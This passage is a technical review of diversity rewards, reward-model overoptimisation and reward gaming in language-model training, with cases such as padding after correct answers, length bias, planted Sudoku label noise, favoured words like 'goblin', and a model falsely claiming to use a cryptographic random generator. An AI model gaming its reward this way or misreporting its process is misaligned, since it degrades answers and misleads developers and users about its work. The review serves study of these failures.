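The sum ranks the outputs sensibly when the weight is 1, but puts the nonsense first when the weight is 3. The group's average reward is then 1.95, so GRPO would make the nonsense more likely and the six ordinary answers less likely. The gated reward averages 1.61, and only the nonsense scores below that.

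The product needs no weight and also gives the right order here. But if the nonsense mistakenly got a quality score of 0.3, its product would be 0.27, higher than an ordinary answer's, though the gate would still exclude it. If its quality score were 0.5, the nonsense would pass the gate with its full diversity credit, and its reward of 3.2 would be the highest in the group. Both methods depend on the quality score being low for nonsense.

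Experiments confirm that the weight matters. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested sums with diversity weights of 1, 10 and 100. The lowest weight brought only a modest gain in diversity, while the higher ones brought large gains but lowered accuracy on general benchmarks when the model answered in its diverse mode. Chen and colleagues had a similar result when they added 0.1 × I to their matrix instead of I. For a group of two, this raises the difference in log det between unrelated texts and duplicates from 0.29 to 1.75, so diversity counts about six times as much. On Dolly, a collection of general instructions, distinct-1 doubled from 0.28 to 0.57 while the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. (The paper gives 5.92 elsewhere for the same starting point, but the fall is large either way.)

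### Padding after a correct answer

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a quality reward that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In their example, it correctly works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then starts an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of 5. The added text raises the diversity score because it varies between outputs, and it can't affect the answer check.

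Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the response's, but the model still earned credit for useless text. After correctly calculating how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it added an invented problem about walking Bobby's dog, which was similar enough to the prompt to be rewarded. The researchers give examples of both failures but don't report how often either occurred.

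They replaced the answer check with a reward model that scores the whole response, and report that the padding then disappeared. Pass@10 rose to 91.2%, from 87.9% with the reward model alone, while pass@1 was almost unchanged at 76.3%, so the model had gained some variety that helped it solve problems. Another method in the same comparison, which gives extra reward to improbable responses, produced far more varied wording, with a distinct-4 of 0.86 compared with 0.42. But its pass@10 was 80.4%, lower than with no diversity reward.

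Li and colleagues found similar padding when they multiplied correctness by lexical diversity, defined as the share of a response's 4-grams that appear in no other response. Wrong answers received no reward, yet Qwen3-4B-Base often switched languages or added reflections on the problem. In one example, it gave the answer 8, then wrote about what it had learned and rated the question's difficulty. Multiplying by correctness could not prevent this because a correct answer scored 1 regardless of what followed it. Average pass@1 on four competition benchmarks was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO without a diversity reward.

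### Long wrong answers and short rationales

Rewarding diversity in wrong answers does more damage. Hu and colleagues compared four versions of their reward, giving diversity credit to correct responses only, to wrong ones only, to all responses, or to all responses with a length penalty. When wrong answers earned credit, responses became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. On a problem the model can't solve, the diversity credit is the only reward it can get, and a longer response has more room for diversity. The length penalty stopped responses from growing, but accuracy remained poor because the model could still earn the credit without solving the problem.

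Their remedy is to give the credit only to correct responses:

R = r + λ × c × min(div, σ)

where r is the usual reward, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, σ caps the diversity credit, and the weight λ shrinks during training. Unlike a product, this formula lets an ordinary correct answer keep its full basic reward. The answer check can still miss padding, but the cap and the shrinking weight limit what padding can earn. That may be why this version did not produce runaway lengths, although Hu and colleagues didn't test the cap separately from the other conditions in their comparison.

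With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of GRPO that already encourages exploration averaged 40.7% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The BLEU-based reward raised this to 42.3%, and the formula-based reward raised it to 43.0%. On three benchmarks from other fields, the average rose from 55.2% to 58.4% with the BLEU-based reward and to 56.5% with the formula-based one. These gains are modest, but a model can't produce them by padding its output.

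Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that their diversity bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged, but the bonus can change which policies are best. They define the bonus for each new token as the change it makes to the response's diversity. A classic result in reinforcement learning allows bonuses of this kind only if they cancel by the end of the response, and these add up to the response's final diversity instead. Two correct answers can therefore earn different rewards, and a policy that always writes the more ordinary one is no longer optimal. The practical evidence for crediting only correct answers is stronger than the theorem.

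An older experiment had the opposite problem, producing text that was too short. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Large (0.7 billion parameters) to write a brief rationale before answering a question. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background facts, they rewarded rationales that a larger model judged to be factually correct. Repeating a true statement is an easy way to stay factual, and when asked whether a snow leopard can swim, T5-Large wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice.

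They then added a reward for lexical diversity within each rationale:

diversity = distinct-2 × distinct-3 × distinct-4

The repeated sentence about the leopard scores 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or 0.22, so this reward discourages repetition. But the model began to write incomplete rationales. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia and stopped, without mentioning Venus. That sentence is true, and it repeats no 2-gram, so its diversity score is 1, the maximum. Neither reward measured whether the rationale supported an answer.

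### What multiplication adds

Li and colleagues' main method, DARLING, multiplies a reward model's score by the classifier-based diversity score. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. "Rescaling" means dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a standard GRPO step that DARLING omits.

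| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | ArenaHard win rate, creative writing (%) | Different answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality only, no rescaling | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality + classifier diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 5.23 |
| Quality × 4-gram diversity | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × classifier diversity | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

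Rewarding diversity preserved the variety that ordinary training removed. The paper also attributes better quality to the diversity reward, but more than half of the gain on AlpacaEval came from dropping the rescaling. When neither run used rescaling, adding the diversity reward raised scores by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on creative writing, and the creative writing gain is well within the margin of error.

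Multiplying quality and diversity was also not clearly better than adding them. Once the researchers had put the two on the same scale, the sum did slightly worse on AlpacaEval and about as well on the other two measures. They prefer the product mainly because it doesn't require matching scales or choosing a weight. The choice of diversity measure mattered more. The 4-gram reward matched the classifier on quality but produced far fewer different answers.

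When quality is either 0 or 1, multiplying it by diversity can discourage a correct solution because it is common. If six of eight solutions are correct and equivalent, one is correct and unusual, and one is wrong, the six earn 2/7 each and the unusual one earns 1. The average reward is 0.34, so training would make the common correct solution slightly less likely. DARLING still raised average pass@1 in competition mathematics, by 3.5 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 1.9 for one with 14 billion. Pass@128 rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

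Some of the paper's sample answers are less encouraging. One user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without DARLING training answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version names three different shops in four answers, but justifies each choice at length. Asked to pick a number, it claims in three of four answers to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which is almost certainly false. Li and colleagues regard the varied explanations as a strength, but a reader might see them as padding that makes repeated answers look different. The paper shows no answers to the same prompts from a model trained on quality alone, so the quality reward could also be responsible for the explanations.

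### A gate set by the starting model

A fixed quality threshold would be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others. *Forty Shades of Blue* therefore scores five answers from the starting model to each prompt with a reward model, and sets the threshold at

τ = s_min + α(s_max − s_mean)

where s_min, s_mean and s_max are the lowest, average and highest of the five scores. An output with score s then earns

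R = λ_q μ tanh((s − τ)/σ) + λ_d g × div + penalties

where g is 1 if s is at least τ and 0 otherwise, σ grows with the gap between s_mean and s_min, and λ_q, μ and λ_d are weights. The penalties apply to excessive length, the wrong language and formatting faults.

If the starting model's answers score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer can therefore receive diversity credit even if it scores below the starting model's average of 4. The gate excludes very poor answers but does little to favour excellent answers over good ones, because the tanh function levels off at high scores. Among answers far above the threshold, the reward depends almost entirely on diversity.

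During training, the model writes six answers to each prompt, each with a different instruction such as "You are role 1". Users can leave this instruction out to get ordinary answers, or include it to get varied ones. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the starting model, Qwen3-8B, named 18.

A more demanding request shows the limits of this variety. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named it once, along with *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Four of these six titles contain "night", and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel by Michael Connelly, seems unlikely to appear often on such lists.

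The main comparison combines diversity on open-ended prompts with accuracy on seven general benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B without its hidden reasoning step, average embedding distance rose from 0.132 to 0.482 and accuracy from 62.9% to 73.2%. But accuracy was measured on different questions, using single answers written without a role instruction, so it shows that the model kept its general abilities but doesn't measure the quality of its varied answers.

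The benchmarks that score the varied answers themselves show mixed results. Quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on NoveltyBench for the same model, but fell from 4.03 to 3.80 on a test of scientific hypotheses and from 4.25 to 3.96 on a test of research proposals. With hidden reasoning switched on, NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 while embedding distance tripled to 0.80, which looks like over-optimisation.

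The penalties were also necessary. Without the language penalty, mixed-language text sometimes lowered quality, which suggests that such text could pass the gate. Another model, GLM-4-9B, learned to begin its answers with pointless phrases such as "As a model", and its NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Removing the phrases raised it only to about 3.3. The paper attributes this to the reward model, which favours wordy answers, and to a length penalty too weak to compensate.

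### Whether the reported diversity was the rewarded diversity

Since a rise in the rewarded score shows only that training worked, the table compares what each method rewarded with what its developers measured.

| Source | Diversity in the reward | Diversity in the results | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Volume spanned by embeddings | Distinct-n, self-BLEU and a similar overlap score, ratings by GPT-4o-mini and people | Reward-model scores, mathematics accuracy |
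| Li and colleagues | Classifier of meaning | Classifier trained on the same human labels, distinct 4-grams | Comparisons by language models, mathematics accuracy |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 − BLEU, or share of new formulas | The same two scores | Accuracy, pass@k, rankings by a language model |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Different n-grams within a rationale | The same score | Answer accuracy, human preferences |
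| *Forty Shades of Blue* | Distance from the nearest embedding | Average embedding distance, another embedding-based score, a trained discriminator | Benchmark accuracy, task quality scores |

Chen and colleagues have the most independent evidence of diversity. They rewarded distance between embeddings but measured diversity by word overlap. Human readers also compared answers to 18 prompts and, on average, found the new model's answers more varied for 17 and equally varied for one. The evidence of quality is less independent, because the scores outside mathematics come from the same reward model used in training and the readers rated only diversity.

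Hu and colleagues report the scores they rewarded in training as evidence of exploration, but their case doesn't depend on those scores. They also report accuracy and pass@k, which are good evidence because a correct answer to an unseen problem is close to what a user of a mathematics model wants. Ramnath and colleagues' diversity score was already 0.95 or higher on all five of their question sets before the reward training, so it could hardly improve. Their best evidence is that human judges preferred only the new model's rationales for 67% to 83% of questions, depending on the set. That result is for the final method, which rewarded plausibility and support for the right answer as well as diversity.

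In *Forty Shades of Blue*, the discriminator's score sometimes fell as average embedding distance rose. For GLM-4-9B on NoveltyBench, embedding distance rose from 0.408 to 0.521 while the discriminator's score fell from 0.544 to 0.502. For Llama-3.1-8B on scientific hypotheses, embedding distance rose from 0.207 to 0.324 while the discriminator's score fell from 0.469 to 0.410. The discriminator isn't fully independent of embedding distance, since it also uses embeddings, but its training labels come from a model that classifies whether one text implies another. Its lower scores suggest that part of the gain in embedding distance did not come from more distinct content.

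These methods reward variety in words, formulas or meaning, but none of their main experiments rewards variety in sentence structure. *Forty Shades of Blue* suggests that a syntactic measure could replace embedding distance in its reward. The gate would then have to exclude text that varies its grammar pointlessly, but a reward model might well score such text above the threshold because each sentence is acceptable by itself.

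## Reward models that mistake surface features for quality

Several of the diversity methods relied on a reward model to stop bad text from earning credit. But a reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and an answer chosen for its accuracy may also be longer or have more bold type. The training data records which answer people chose but not their reason.

### Fitting scores to preferences

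A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, R(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 as a way of ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

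Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other one. If the preferred answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

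A reward model that could detect only which of two answers is longer would minimize its loss by scoring the longer one higher by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of pairs the longer answer wins. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of human preferences between long answers to open questions. The best bonus for length would be 0.23. This bonus is correct as a prediction about WebGPT's pairs, but it becomes a problem when a policy can earn it by writing more.

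A real reward model takes the whole text as input, so it could in principle reward length only for the part of human preference that accuracy and clarity don't explain. But length is much easier to detect than accuracy, and a few thousand noisy comparisons may not be enough to separate their effects.

### Gold and proxy scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, was the first careful measurement of what happens when a policy optimises a reward model. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation.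 They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. It rose at first and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here the starting policy has a score of 0, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

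The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using only data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues interpret α as how much of the gain is lost to the regressional effect, and β as mostly the extremal effect, which eventually makes quality fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 standard deviations, with about 1,400 samples per prompt. Halving β doubles the peak gain, but reaching it would take about 200 billion samples, so a developer using best-of-n would never see the decline.

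More training data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters rather than 1.2 billion, gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

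Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would. Lambert states in his textbook that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings, so the disagreement is unresolved.

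All these curves measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model. If the gold model also gives padded answers higher scores, a policy that pads will do well on both, and the curves won't show that its answers got worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not capture the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also note that reward models tend to correlate with one another, so the results might not transfer to human judgement.

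Lambert describes an experiment closer to real use. Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. The experiment reproduces the divergence without a gold model, but the two reward models would still share any bias found throughout the dataset.

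### Later measurements

Training without a separate reward model does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's comparisons in place of a gold score. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

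Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) clarified the effect of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and belonged to a different model family from the proxies, which had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach with best-of-n sampling. This peak rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. That growth is very slow, since √(log M) increases by only 40% over the whole range. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992), so the slowness is better established than the exact curve.

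Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for an idealised case in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. The gain, in standard deviations, is at most

√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. They conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). If it grows more slowly, the developer wastes some of what the comparisons could teach, and if it grows faster, the policy risks over-optimisation. The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The researchers also leave two tests to future work, one with human preferences and one with a policy that actually goes through training, since their own experiments only selected or reweighted finished answers.

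### Three causes of undeserved reward

Gao's curves show that quality falls, but not what the policy has started to write. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) looks at the text and identifies three ways a bad pattern can earn a high reward: noise-induced correlation, naturally occurring correlation and covariate shift.

Noise-induced correlation arises when annotators mislabel a group of texts in the same way. Pang and colleagues created it on purpose with Sudoku grids, because a program can check whether a grid is valid. Among a million training examples, they labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and these were the only training grids that ended in 7. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted each of 1,000 other invalid grids that ended in 7.

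They then used the reward model to train a model that completes partly filled grids. The average reward rose above 0.8, and about 85% of the completed grids ended in 7, but the share that were valid never reached 15%. A model trained to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right. The experiment is a harsh test because the reward model's training data contained no correctly labelled grid ending in 7. It shows that errors in 0.05% of the data can ruin training, but not that they usually do.

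A surface feature can correlate with quality in the training data even when annotators make no mistakes. In a set of Chinese-English translations, experts marked incorrect words and left 98.3% of ellipses unmarked, probably rightly. But a reward model trained on these marks gave "..." a nearly perfect score, and after a while more than three-quarters of the policy's translations contained one. BLEU was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never rose above 21.0 afterwards.

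In another run, the favoured word was "conduct". It made up only 0.01% of the annotated words, but experts had accepted about 95% of its uses. The policy began to write that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" and that people "have been able to conduct attention". All these translation runs used a KL penalty, but it didn't prevent this.

Training causes covariate shift by moving the policy towards texts unlike any that the annotators rated. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser with a reward for being faithful to the source articles. The shortest summary in the annotated data had seven tokens, so the reward model had no examples of shorter ones to learn from. After training, more than 90% of the summaries had at most two tokens, so they could hardly misreport the articles but were useless.

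A test on held-out preference data can miss all three problems, just as a correlation check can miss rare word salad.

### How much of the gain was length

Length is the best-studied surface feature that naturally correlates with preferences. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets, then used reinforcement learning to optimise 7-billion-parameter language models against them. The WebGPT dataset contains preferences from human annotators. Stack contains answers to technical questions and uses upvotes as preferences. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with instructions that made one less helpful.

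To separate the effect of length from everything else, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. A gain within a bin can't come from longer answers, apart from differences of a few tokens.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Accuracy of the reward model (%) | 61.5 | 70 | 80 |
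| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |

On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The 0.02 figure is unreliable because answers became so much longer after training that few length bins contained answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, 15.1% of the gain was not due to length. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had less room to gain by writing more.

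The correlation of 0.72 is surprisingly strong for a dataset in which the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. Throughout training, the reward models gave similar scores to the two answers in most pairs. Their few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. So the reward models had learned little from most of the data and relied heavily on a small number of easy pairs.

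Longer answers may also be better answers. To test this, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that measures only length:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length. As the last two rows of the table show, policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on a learned reward model. A surface score therefore did improve the text, at least according to the language models that compared the answers.

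Those judges may themselves favour length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-trained answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons with the starting model. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. The KL penalty seems to have been important. Without it, the length-trained policy's win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD, even though its answers got longer. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers with description instead. These results suggest that length can work as a crude reward, but a learned reward model should clearly beat it, and the ones tested did not.

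### Taking length out of the reward

The simplest correction is to balance the training data so that longer answers win and lose equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this with mixed results. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, which suggests that it had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, its scores still correlated with length at 0.62. But on Stack, the policy wrote shorter answers than before training (148 tokens, down from 203), and they beat the ordinary policy's answers in 57% of comparisons. Balancing probably works only when the reward model can learn something other than length from the preferences.

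Other methods try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. ODIN splits the reward into a quality part and a length part, and trains the policy on the quality part alone. A more recent method, Crome, adds altered versions of answers to the training data to teach the reward model to distinguish real improvements from changes in style.

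Newer reward models may instead be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on mathematics questions, because the length of an answer there need not affect its correctness. An older model based on DeBERTa scored wordy versions of correct answers higher, but some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and scored them lower. A developer who adds a length penalty without first testing the reward model could therefore make an existing bias worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that suppressing length everywhere can also remove useful information.

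*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly warns that a reward model usually relies on several surface features at once. If a developer removes the reward for length, the policy can shift toward other features that accompany length, most likely flattery and a confident tone. This would be worse for readers, who can skim a long answer but may not notice that a confident one is wrong. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for several features, including paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and words copied from the question. A program can count all of these, but flattery and misplaced confidence are much harder to measure and therefore to correct for.

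Correcting for length also doesn't prevent over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but win rates still declined, possibly more than without the correction.

### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also favour a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming until use of the words rose again with GPT-5.4.

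OpenAI then found that most mentions of "goblin" came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional playful style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. The company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

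This reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks that reused outputs helped to spread the habit. Reinforcement learning made the word more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the word more likely still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

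The account is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward or without the reused outputs, so it's unclear how much each contributed. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on preferences or from a prompted language model.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool. Removing the reward addresses the cause more directly than filtering, which might not have been enough on its own. Pang and colleagues suspect that a policy whose favourite word is blocked will find another.

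None of OpenAI's evaluations flagged the problem. A vocabulary score would also have missed it, because one "little goblin" in an answer doesn't lower its type-token ratio. Users and employees noticed the habit because they read many answers.

### Ensembles, early stopping and fresh labels

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. An odd phrase that one model happens to score highly then earns little unless the others score it highly too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that, in experiments, cautious ways of combining scores can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when the labels are noisy. But they don't eliminate reward hacking, because all the models in the ensemble share some errors.

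Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1, and that each model's error has a shared part and a private part, each with a variance of 0.5. If all of these are independent and normally distributed, half of the gain in score from selecting outputs by one model's score is a real gain in quality. Averaging five models reduces the private variance to 0.1 and raises the real share to 1/1.6, or 62.5%. Adding more models can't raise it above two-thirds, because the shared variance stays at 0.5.

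Ensembles of reward models work better when their members are pretrained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, in which the members share one base model and differ only in their output layers or in small add-on modules. These designs lose the differences in pretraining that make an ensemble most useful. Even separately pretrained models would probably all learn to favour longer responses if they were trained on the same preference data.

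Early stopping avoids the worst of the decline if the developer knows when it begins. In Gao's experiment the gold score showed where the peak was, but in practice a developer has to estimate it from new human judgements or a second reward model. If the second model had the same bias, its scores would keep rising after quality had begun to fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that less optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward. On WebGPT, a policy stopped halfway would still have increased its reward mostly by writing longer answers. Stopping each run at its best point also wouldn't have removed the goblins from the data that OpenAI reused for later models.

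Fresh labels do more to correct the reward. Developers can collect new preferences on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and continue, so that annotators can reject whatever the policy has begun to exploit. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. The estimate leaves α unchanged, so the regressional loss would remain. Pang and colleagues consider the approach effective but worry about its cost, especially for translation, which needs bilingual annotators. New labels would have exposed the invalid Sudoku grids at once, but they can't correct a preference that the annotators hold. If people choose longer answers than they need, each new round of labels will reward length again.

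## Using one metric for both optimisation and evaluation

Fresh human labels are expensive, so developers often judge a finished system by an automatic metric, sometimes the same one they used to build it. Using the same one is the clearest case of metric interference, since the score then depends on the metric twice. Pombal and colleagues also include a less obvious case, in which a related metric M′ shaped the translation. The reported score is then

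M(x, h(x; M′), r)

where x is the source text, h the translation and r the reference. This score can still come out too high if M′ makes the same mistakes as M.

Interference is direct when a metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in best-of-n sampling. It is indirect when the metric affects the model's weights θ because it was used to filter the training data or as a reward. In the indirect case, the reported score is M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r).

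Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have compared metrics with human ratings for many years. At WMT, an annual machine translation conference, teams translate the same new texts and human raters score many of the translations.

### Four metrics and minimum Bayes risk decoding

ChrF works much like BLEU but compares sequences of characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit for the right word with the wrong ending. Both are lexical metrics, which compare only wording.

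COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. COMET takes the source, the translation and the reference as input, while BLEURT takes only the translation and the reference. Both can recognise a good paraphrase that BLEU would score low. But because they learn from ratings, they can also learn the kind of shortcuts that reward models do.

All four metrics need a reference, and a system translating a new text doesn't have one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the model's own attempts instead. The model samples a set H of candidate translations and a set Y of pseudo-references, which are often the same texts. The system then outputs the candidate

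h* = argmax over h in H of (1/|Y|) × Σ u(h, y)

where the sum runs over every y in Y, and u is the chosen metric, known as the utility metric. Suppose a model samples three translations, and the metric gives 0.8 for A compared with B, 0.6 for A with C and 0.4 for B with C. The averages are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so MBR picks A.

MBR relies on the idea that a mistake in one sample is unlikely to appear in most of the others, so the translation that best agrees with the rest is probably sound. If a mistake does recur across samples, MBR is more likely to select a translation that contains it. The usual alternative is greedy decoding, which takes the model's most probable token at each step and uses no metric.

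### What choosing by COMET did to the other scores

Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidate translations per text from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, and applied MBR with each of the four metrics. The table shows their results for English to Chinese and includes two more trained metrics, COMETKiwi and MetricX. COMETKiwi needs no reference. MetricX predicts errors, so a lower score is better.

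| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

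MBR with COMET raised COMET by more than a point. According to earlier work that Pombal and colleagues cite, a gain of that size would normally mean people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell by 3.5 points and BLEURT by 0.3, so the usual conversion from COMET points to human preference can't be trusted here.

The fall in chrF doesn't prove the translations got worse, because COMET may have favoured freer wording, which lexical metrics penalise even when it's correct. The fall in BLEURT is harder to explain this way, but it was small, and in the other three translation directions every pair of neural metrics agreed. COMETKiwi and MetricX scores both improved, so a team that checked its result with either metric would have found nothing wrong.

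Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with BLEU as its metric slightly lowered the BLEU score in the evaluation. This can happen because MBR scores each candidate against the model's other samples, whereas the results table scores the output against the real reference.

The researchers then checked whether COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on individual texts. In a control comparison of the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, both using greedy decoding, the metrics agreed on more than 70% of texts. When the researchers compared MBR, using COMET as the utility metric, with greedy decoding, agreement dropped to about 63%. COMET rose while chrF fell in roughly a third of texts, and a text whose chrF stayed the same still gained almost two COMET points on average.

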